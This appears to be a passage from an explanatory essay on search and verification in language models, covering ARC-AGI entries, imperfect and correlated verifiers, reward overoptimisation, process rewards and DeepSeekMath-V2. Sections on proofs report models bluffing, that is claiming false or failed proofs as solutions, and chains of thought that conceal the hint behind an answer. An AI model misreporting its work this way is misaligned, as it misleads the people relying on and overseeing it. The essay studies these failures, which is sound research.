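Vague instructions can also score better than they should, because the model following them may guess correctly what they mean. It may then guess differently on the test input. Berman reports having more than 100,000 records of models reasoning their way to obviously false instructions. A model can reason for 20 minutes and then claim that a plainly asymmetrical object is symmetrical. A Python function can be wrong too, but it does exactly what is written in it every time.

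This dependence on the model may explain why the method appeared so late. Trelis claims in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the method was not possible with models weaker than Grok 4. It also takes a lot of compute. Running a Python function takes almost none, whereas testing 40 sets of instructions on three examples takes 120 runs of a large model, plus the calls that write the instructions.

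### The same month and the same model, but in Python

Two weeks before Berman's entry, Eric Pang had submitted a system that also used Grok 4 but wrote its rules in Python. To avoid starting from nothing on every puzzle, Pang first ran the system through 1,000 public training tasks and kept the most promising program from each, building a library of 538 programs. For each new task, the system scores every program in the library on the examples and chooses two, favouring those with high scores. The system gives Grok 4 these two programs, along with the places where their outputs are wrong, and Grok 4 writes a new one. It does this five times in each of two rounds, for ten model calls per task, and the best new program joins the library.

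ARC Prize ran both systems on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and its leaderboard confirms both scores. It lists total costs of $3,648 for Berman's system and $476 for Pang's, or $30.40 and $3.97 for each of the 120 tasks. Berman's post gives a cost only for ARC-AGI-1, $8.42 per task. The costs for Grok 4 alone come from Pang's results table, as Kellogg describes it in *the top 2 ARC entries are by individuals*.

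| System | Rule written in | Candidates per task | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | No separate rule | None | 66.7% ($1.01 per task) | 16.0% ($2.17 per task) |
| Pang | Python | 10 | 77.1% ($2.56) | 26.0% ($3.97) |
| Berman | English | Up to 40 | 79.6% ($8.42) | 29.4% ($30.40) |

On ARC-AGI-2, Berman's score amounts to about 35 tasks and Pang's to about 31, so English is ahead by four tasks. On the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 it is ahead by two or three. If we treat the two ARC-AGI-2 scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

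√(0.294 × 0.706 / 120 + 0.260 × 0.740 / 120) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 percentage points, while the actual difference is 3.4 points.

Chance could easily explain the gap, even though the scores are not really independent because both systems faced the same tasks. The evidence for English would be strongest if Berman's system solved every task that Pang's did and four more. Even then, if the two languages were equally good, each of those four tasks would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all come out the same way one time in eight. If Pang's system also solved some tasks that Berman's missed, a lead of four would be even weaker evidence.

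The benefit of searching is much clearer than any difference between English and Python. Grok 4 alone solved about 19 of the 120 tasks, so search added about 12 tasks in Python and 16 in English. Both systems also gained more than ten points on ARC-AGI-1.

Even a larger gap between Berman's and Pang's systems would have been hard to attribute to the choice of English or code, because the systems differed in other ways. Berman's made up to four times as many candidates and spent almost eight times as much per task on ARC-AGI-2. Pang's had a library built from 1,000 other puzzles, while Berman's began each puzzle afresh. They also used different prompts and different ways of choosing what to revise. Kellogg later added a correction saying that Berman had combined models from several companies, which would be another difference, but Berman's post mentions only Grok 4.

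The difference is also smaller than it sounds, because Pang's prompt told Grok 4 to reason step by step before writing code. Both systems used informal reasoning to come up with a rule, but wrote it down differently for testing.

### What changed in 2026

Imbue, an AI company, came closer to a controlled test by trying both English and Python within one system. Its search starts with a Python function and has a model alter it over as many as 16 rounds. When Imbue tried writing the rules only in English, it saw no significant improvement, and the model costs rose considerably. Imbue gives no figures for this trial, so we can't tell how small a difference it could have detected. But the result agrees with the comparison between Berman and Pang, where English did about as well as Python and cost far more.

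Imbue settled on having the model first describe the rule in English and then translate it into Python. With this method, scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 12.1 to 34.0 per cent for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, from 34.0 to 61.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and from 88.1 to 95.1 per cent for Google's stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imbue measured these scores itself on the public tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with Berman's and Pang's.

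Imbue also had to deal with rules that fit the examples but fail on the test input, so its search through code used some informal judgment as well as an exact check. The examples determine 90 per cent of a program's score. Another 7 per cent comes from a model's assessment of whether the program would work on the test inputs, which it might not if, for instance, it looks only for red lines. The remaining 3 per cent rewards short programs with few fixed numbers and colours.

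Johan Land, an independent researcher, relied much more heavily on such judgment in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). His system makes up to 29 attempts at each test input. In 8 of them a model works from a text version of the puzzle, in 10 it works from a picture, and in 11 it writes code. In the text and picture attempts, the model explains its reasoning and gives a grid directly, so there is no separate rule to run on the examples. Three instances of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts side by side, including the reasoning, and each nominates two grids. The system scored 72.9 per cent on the semi-private tasks at $38.99 per task, the highest verified score when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026.

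In Land's public results, the system made all 29 attempts on 130 test inputs. Only text attempts solved 2 of these inputs, only picture attempts solved 6, and only code attempts solved 7. Code solved 18 that text missed, and text solved 7 that code missed. But code had three more attempts than text, and in most of them the system could run and debug its program. The best form also depended on the puzzle. In one that resembles zooming in with a magnifying glass, 7 of the 10 picture attempts were right and none of the 11 code attempts were. Another requires tracing the edges of shapes, and only code solved it. It therefore seems better to search in several forms than in one.

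The judges picked correct grids for 7 more test inputs than a majority vote did. In one case, 12 attempts gave the same wrong grid and 8 gave another, and the judges still included the only correct grid among their choices. But for 17 of the 167 public test inputs, they passed over a correct attempt. One of these puzzles shows water flowing downwards in the examples, then adds walls in the test input. Most of the attempts ignored the walls, and the judges chose those attempts. An exact check on the examples wouldn't have helped either, because the examples contain no walls.

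These figures come from a single run on tasks that Land had also used to tune the system. He did not test whether the judges needed to read the reasoning or could have chosen just as well from the grids alone.

Meanwhile, single models caught up. When Berman and Pang submitted their systems, no model scored above 16 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by itself. By the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2 per cent. In February, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that spends longer on each question, reached 84.6 per cent, well above Land's score, without an outside program to generate and test candidates.

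Some of this work has probably moved into the model's own chain of thought. On one puzzle that Chollet and colleagues examined, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. Deep Think is a single model, but Google may run several chains at once inside it.

Part of the rise may come from familiarity with the puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC data, and said it did not know how much this helped.

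Code remains popular for ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, in which the solver must work out the rules of small games by playing them. One entry on ARC Prize's leaderboard writes a Python model of each game, verifies it and uses it to plan moves. It scored 99 per cent in July. An April entry that keeps its confirmed findings in a notes file scored 43.9 per cent. Both scores are self-reported on public games, and the two systems differ in much more than how they record what they learn.

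On ARC-AGI, searching in English works about as well as searching in Python. It costs more and needs a model that can follow its own instructions, but people spend less effort expressing rules in code. These results rely on checking candidates against the example grids, or on judges choosing among grids that ARC Prize can mark exactly. In 2024, Berman wrote of his first system that an ARC guess is easy to verify because one can run it on the examples. He did not see how to verify that an open-ended argument is sound without a checker that is itself guessing.

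## What happens to search when the checker makes mistakes?

A checker that sometimes makes mistakes can still be better than none. How much it helps depends on how often it accepts wrong answers and how rare the right ones are.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

If a model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

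1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. It is the score a system would get if its verifier never made a mistake.

Now suppose the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, its false positive rate. Among all attempts, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

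pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This formula does not include the number of attempts, k. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the share that are correct stays the same.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers (t = 0.9) and 5 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.05), and 5 per cent of attempts at a question are right (p = 0.05). Out of 10,000 attempts, 500 are right and the verifier accepts 450 of them. It also accepts 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so only about 49 per cent of the accepted answers are right. On a harder question with p = 0.01, it accepts 90 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so the share falls to about 15 per cent. If f were 0, as it nearly is for Lean's kernel, the share would be 100 per cent however hard the question. A low t does much less damage, because a system that rejects a right answer can usually keep trying until it finds another.

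Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two quantities. If a system submits a random accepted answer, and nothing when the verifier rejects them all, it submits a right answer with probability

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ),

where a = pt is the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. For the harder question, with p = 0.01, this gives:

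| Attempts | At least one is right | System submits a right answer | System submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 15.3% | 84% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 15.4% | 85% |

With ten attempts, the system does nearly as well as it would with a perfect verifier. By a hundred attempts, it has stopped improving, so an experiment with only a few attempts can make a verifier look better than it is.

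One remedy is to require several approvals. If three verifiers with the same error rates judge independently, all three accept a right answer with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and a wrong one with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. At p = 0.01, about 98 per cent of answers with three approvals are right, up from 15 per cent with one. The system rejects about a quarter of the right answers, a small loss for that gain.

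### Judges that make the same mistakes

The 98 per cent depends on the three verifiers making their mistakes independently. Language models learn from much the same text and tend to accept the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated.

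Extra judges help less if their mistakes overlap even a little. Suppose each judge accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, and one wrong answer in a hundred is plausible enough that every judge accepts it. Requiring three approvals then raises the share of right answers among those accepted to only about 42 per cent, and adding judges won't remove the wrong answers that they all accept. Real judges' mistakes can overlap far more. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight judge models.

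Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, borrow a formula from survey statistics, where interviewing a whole household gives less information than interviewing the same number of strangers. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judge models in an earlier study had a correlation of about 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

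Letting a panel of judges decide by majority can make the accepted answers less reliable. If 60 per cent of judges would accept a wrong answer, a single judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, but a large panel accepts it almost always. The panel also accepts right answers more often when most judges recognise them. Its accepted answers are more reliable than a single judge's only if acceptance of right answers grows by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones. With real judge models, Iyengar found that majority decisions made the accepted answers less reliable on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

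Tests written by a model can have the same weakness. *Verification Trap* (2026) used such tests to choose among 64 programs, in cases where the tests shared the solver's false premise about the task. Using 30 tests instead of 5 barely changed the number of avoidable wrong choices on one benchmark, and changed it only modestly on another.

### Right answers that the system fails to pick

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, can exceed the share solved by the attempt finally selected. They had Llama 3 models attempt mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. Where a program could check the attempts, as with Lean proofs, any gain in coverage also raised the final score. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests for the repairs, another open model fixed 15.9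 per cent of the bugs with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 per cent.

Selection was much harder on word problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, where the system had to choose an answer without seeing the key. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, with a learned reward model, and by a vote weighted by that model's scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

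Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had reached the right answer to school-level problems, and judged over 90 per cent of them sound. This suggests that the missed answers were not just lucky guesses, and that a better verifier could have identified them by their reasoning.

Coverage can grow more slowly than the formula suggests, because problems differ in difficulty. The smaller Llama model solved the average MATH problem 27 per cent of the time. With p = 0.27, the formula predicts coverage of 96 per cent after ten attempts, but the real figure was 61 per cent, according to Iyengar. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so ten attempts at those rarely helped.

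Majority voting doesn't rely on a verifier that can make mistakes, but as the number of attempts grows, the vote becomes more likely to pick the model's most common answer, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer on 40 per cent of attempts and the same wrong answer on the rest, a vote among three attempts is right 35 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

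Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of the MATH-500 problems. At least one attempt was right on 88 per cent of the problems, while picking the most common answer by vote levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64 attempts. The right answer had more than half the votes on only 20 per cent of the problems, so voting usually succeeded because the wrong answers were divided.

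Models' wrong answers were much less divided in a test on law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. That is high, even though some agreement is inevitable when there are few options. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Shared mistakes are probably only part of the reason the vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models could also outvote it.

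### When another attempt makes things worse

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that extra attempts can do harm even if the share of right answers among the accepted ones doesn't depend on k. The experiment used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks whose tests miss many mistakes. Models wrote at least 200 programs per task. The original tests served as the verifier, and the much more thorough tests in HumanEval+ showed which accepted programs were right.

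Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the thorough ones. Some models therefore could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty, C, for each wrong one the checker accepted. Submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above C/(1 + C), which is 80 per cent for C = 4. At that penalty, all four models they plotted did best with five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free. If the penalty was large enough, it was best not to try at all.

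An answer accepted after a string of rejections is less likely to be right, because the rejections suggest that the problem is hard. Suppose half the problems are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.01, and the verifier again has t = 0.9 and f = 0.05. If the verifier accepts the first attempt, that answer has an 86 per cent chance of being right. If it rejects the first five, there is a 95 per cent chance that the problem is hard, and an accepted sixth attempt has only about a 40 per cent chance of being right. For any one problem, an accepted answer is as likely to be right on the sixth attempt as on the first, but by the sixth attempt most of the easy problems have already had an answer accepted.

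These experiments covered only programming, with human-written tests. The argument applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, though the best stopping point will differ.

### Spending more on the verifier

More checking can help even when a model checks its own answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer up to 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting proofs and looked for errors. Each answer's score was the average of its verdicts. If the top answers had similar scores but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs.

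| Test | Questions | One attempt | Majority vote of 200 | Self-verification of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of 200 attempts gave the answer 1, so the majority vote chose 1. Only one attempt gave the correct answer, 601. The verifier gave 601 a score of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 0.36 for the answer 1.

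A verifier that only accepted or rejected answers, with a pass mark of 0.7, would also have accepted the wrong answer that scored 0.76. With scores, the system can pick the top answer instead. Iyengar shows that the limit then depends on the share of the very highest-scoring answers that are right, which may be much larger than the share among all accepted answers.

Without direct comparisons between answers, self-verification solved only 457 of the MATH problems, slightly fewer than the majority vote. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can use disagreements between two answers to locate possible errors. They also found that the models of the time had difficulty finding errors unaided. On a collection of hard cases from these experiments, GPT-4o recognised only 31 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong, a false positive rate of 69 per cent.

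The full procedure would cost about $650 per AIME question. Discarding weak answers early cut the estimate to $200, and using a smaller Gemini model for the checking cut it to $12. Each test was run once, and the AIME exam has only 15 questions, but self-verification beat the vote on all four tests.

Another approach is to combine different verifiers and give some more weight than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) does this with 33 judge models and reward models in a system called Weaver. Weaver has to estimate how accurate each verifier is with hardly any known answers to test it on. If two verifiers err independently and still agree more often than chance, both must be responding to whether the answer is right. Weaver can therefore work out each verifier's accuracy from the pattern of agreement across all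 pairs. It also needs a rough estimate of the share of answers that are right, which it gets from the 1 per cent of questions whose correct answers it has.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in MATH-500 and three multiple-choice collections. The average scores were:

| Way of choosing an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
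| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver closed almost four fifths of the gap between majority voting and a perfect verifier, even though its method assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, which they don't really do. Correlated mistakes still limited its gains, which shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers with similar biases. Self-verification did no better in these experiments than taking the first answer, so Gemini's success with it doesn't carry over to every model and procedure.

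Giving each verifier a fixed weight may also be too crude. *FUSE* (2026), which aims to combine verifiers without any known answers, points out that a verifier can be strong on one question and weak on another.

### Optimising for a flawed score

In all these experiments, the verifier chose among answers from a fixed model. In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to produce answers the verifier overrates.

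The checker's mistakes wouldn't matter much if its scores were equally reliable at every level. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates gave half the improvement that a perfect verifier would have given. More search always helps in this simulation, but less than it would with a perfect verifier. However, the simulation assumes that the correlation is as strong for extreme scores as for ordinary ones.

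In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when answers are optimised for a learned reward. Measuring people's preferences accurately would have taken a great many human judgments, so they used one reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold standard. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on preferences from the first, and then optimised answers for the proxy's score. With enough optimisation, the gold score began to fall. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the model that generates the answers.

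For reinforcement learning, a simple curve describes the gold score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. The gold score at first rises almost in proportion to d, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, and later declines. With natural logarithms, it peaks at about 37 per cent of the distance at which the whole gain would be gone. Developers can't see this peak in the proxy's score, so they need another measure of quality to know when to stop.

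Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found much the same curve when they trained models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). DeepSeek used preference rewards only at the end of R1's training, which is consistent with this finding.

### What researchers have tested on open-ended tasks

Most of the evidence that search helps comes from questions with an answer key or software tests. This includes the results on self-verification and Weaver, where the verifier may be informal but the researchers could still count the right answers exactly. The evidence that too much optimisation does harm is closer to open-ended writing, because reward models learn from preferences between whole responses. Even so, the 2022 experiments used a reward model in place of human judgment, and Rafailov and colleagues used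 GPT-4.

Majority voting is difficult to apply to open-ended writing because two essays almost never match word for word. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) instead grouped answers with the same meaning and held the vote among the groups. The experiment used 250 prompts across open-ended writing, long factual answers and mathematics, with 1 to 64 attempts at each. More attempts improved the results in mathematics, but a judge model's scores for the open-ended answers barely changed. On a typical open-ended prompt, almost all 64 answers meant the same thing, so there was little to choose between. Making the model's output more random lowered its quality.

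The pattern held for three families of small models, of two or three billion parameters each, but larger models may produce more varied answers. Voting by meaning also hides differences that a good judge might notice. If 64 drafts of a legal opinion all recommend six weeks, they form one group, but one may be much better argued than the rest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against voting on prose than against searching prose with a capable judge.

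Questions of fact raise a different difficulty. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of them, more computing did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce false statements, and GPT-5 mini made more of them when it thought for longer. This is consistent with Noam Brown's example of the capital of Bhutan. Checking a fact from memory may still sometimes be easier than recalling it, but *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that this advantage was robust only when the model's exposure to the fact in training fell within a certain range.

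It is also hard to measure how good a verifier of prose is. Iyengar's method estimates t and f from a sample of answers already marked right or wrong, and Weaver needs a few such answers too. For a legal opinion, somebody would have to decide which answers are right, and competent lawyers may disagree. If they do, p is not well defined either. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) tried best-of-N sampling on tasks where human annotators disagree and found that it did not yet work.

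## Can a model check the reasoning itself, and not only the answer?

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. It would also turn 12/24 into 1/4, though 12/24 equals 1/2. A marker who checks only the answer would still give full marks for 16/64. If a model did this in training, an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, would make it more likely to strike out digits again.

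Such luck seems to be rare on school-level problems, where Brown and colleagues found that most of the chains behind right answers were sound. A right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the problem is hard or the answer is easy to guess, and a task that asks for a proof may have no separate answer to compare. Proofs are therefore a good test of whether a model can check informal reasoning. They are in ordinary language, and no program can check their steps as written, but mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

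### Rewarding the steps

Early work on school mathematics found that process rewards, which go to each step, and outcome rewards, which go to the final answer, led to similar results. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two again in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using harder problems, a stronger model and far more human feedback.

A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. To learn more from each label, the researchers picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions. A smaller experiment suggested that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

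The finished process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. One low probability is therefore enough to give a solution a low score. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them gets 0.1 instead, the score falls to 0.08.

For comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from whether final answers were right. Each reward model then picked one solution from up to 1,860 for each of 500 problems from the MATH collection. The process model's choice had the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. The outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each, the process model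 scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome model 63.8 and the majority vote 61.3.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the data might explain part of the gap. A cleaner experiment trained several small reward models on the same set of solutions, with the large process model replacing the human labellers. Some small models learned from its label for each step, some from its label for the whole solution, and some from the answer key alone. Step labels worked best and the answer key worst. Lightman and colleagues think the answer key did poorly because it marks solutions as correct when they reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

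However, the study measured success by final answers, so it shows that judging steps helps to find right answers but gives less evidence about how often the chosen solutions were sound throughout. It also did not test process rewards in reinforcement learning, because the model that wrote the solutions was left unchanged. DeepSeek later tried process rewards for R1 and abandoned them.

### Models that could answer but not prove

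The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for proofs, unlike the AIME, one of the contests students take to qualify for it. In 2025 the best models did about as well on the AIME as top human contestants. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites a score of 99.5 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They did this mostly within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have seen the solutions in training. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with experience of national olympiad teams or their selection graded the proofs out of 7 points, two experts to each problem. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. o4-mini averaged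 8.0, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less. Only one of those seven models' 168 solutions was perfect.

The most common fault was bad logic. Models also called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always holds. Generalizing from a few cases does no harm on an exam that asks only for a number, and an outcome reward would encourage it. On problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, but then boxed the single number 2 as its final answer, a habit it had learned from training with answer keys.

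Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as solutions. Petrov and colleagues noted only two attempts, both by o3, that included an admission of failure.

Newer models write much better proofs. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), a report on the evaluation platform MathArena, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 95.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 47.0. The best score in 2025 was 30 per cent. The two exams had different problems, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

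Bluffing has been harder to fix. For a second test, MathArena took results from the abstracts of recent research papers, altered each one to make it false but still plausible, and told models to try to prove it. A model gets full credit for saying that the statement is false or that it can't find a proof. GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 per cent, GPT-5.4 37.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5. The prompt deliberately pushes models towards a proof, and a neutral request to "prove or disprove" might have given better scores. Even so, GPT-5.4 often claimed to prove false statements, although it could write nearly perfect olympiad proofs.

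### Does the written reasoning show where the answer came from?

A written chain of thought can consist of valid steps and still misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always A, before asking each new question. The models then often chose A even when it was wrong, and their chains of thought gave other reasons for A without mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, planted hints to the answer in questions for models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in fewer than half of the cases where it changed their answer.

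Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a related mismatch. They had models write proofs in a very small formal language for logic, so that a program could find the first faulty step. They then asked the models whether single inferences were valid, and the models often rejected inferences they had used in their own proofs. So a model's use of a step doesn't reliably show that it would accept the step as valid, and the model may be able to find some of its own mistakes by checking the steps separately.

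A grader can still check a proof from its text alone, because a proof is valid if each step follows, even if the model found it by a lucky guess. The mismatch matters more for advice. If a model recommends one of two job candidates because of a hint in the prompt, then writes a sensible-looking case based on the candidate's experience, a grader could approve every sentence and miss the actual reason.

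### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns to judge proofs

In November 2025 DeepSeek released a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and was trained using another model's judgments of its proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain that models trained on final answers were poor at judging proofs and often accepted ones with obvious flaws. They therefore trained the judging model, which they call the verifier, first.

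They collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with sound logic but small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap gets 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, lists the faults it finds and then gives a score of its own. Its reward in training is

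1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided that it follows the required format. If the expert gave 0.5, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0.5 for a score of 0 or 1.

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it lists don't exist. Its verdict can therefore be right for the wrong reasons, like the answer in the 16/64 example.

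DeepSeek closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's report, and judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. It learned from reports that experts had graded. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the verifier's score was right. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier assigned the 0.96, though, so that figure would not reflect flaws in the reports that the meta-verifier can't recognise.

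With the verifier in place, Shao and colleagues trained a model to write proofs. They had noticed that a model that writes a proof and reviews it in the same response tends to declare it correct, even when the separate verifier easily finds mistakes. They therefore made the review part of the task. The prover writes a proof, then a review of that proof with a score, and its reward is

R = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the review).

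The accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the prover's score and the verifier's, and the quality is the meta-verifier's mark. A response in the wrong format gets nothing. If the quality mark is 1 throughout, the rewards are:

| Proof, according to the verifier | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete (1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Small errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
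| Small errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal error (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error (0) | 1 | 0.00 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting failure than for falsely claiming success, but a much lower one than for a correct proof. It therefore does best by checking its draft for mistakes and fixing them before it answers.

The formula rewards the prover for giving its best guess, even when it is unsure. Suppose the prover estimates that a proof has a 60 per cent chance of being complete and a 40 per cent chance of being worthless. A self-score of 1 then earns 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average, a self-score of 0 earns 0.096, and a cautious 0.5 earns 0.12. Claiming success earns more on average whenever the chance of a complete proof is above one half. Because the self-score is compared with the verifier's score, the prover learns to predict the verifier, which is the same as honesty only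 to the extent that the verifier is right.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to find, and its proofs became harder for people to label. DeepSeek therefore had the verifier write many reports on each new proof and the meta-verifier check each complaint. If enough reports with the lowest score held up, the proof got that score as its label. If no complaint held up, it got a 1. DeepSeek sent disputed proofs to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgment in their checks. If every report missed a fault, the flawed proof would still enter the training data labelled as correct.

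For the hardest problems, the finished model runs a search without any exact check. It writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews before any revision. It then selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and eight reviews of each, preferring reviews that found faults. It writes a new proof from each pairing of a proof with one of its reviews. The model repeats this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 of its reviews.

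Experts graded the highest-ranked proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. When the model failed, it had usually identified the real faults in its proof. It also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-contest problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports an outside test, in which the organisers of the 2025 Putnam graded proofs from a later DeepSeek model that used the same search procedure. That model scored 86 per cent, which would have put it among the top three human contestants.

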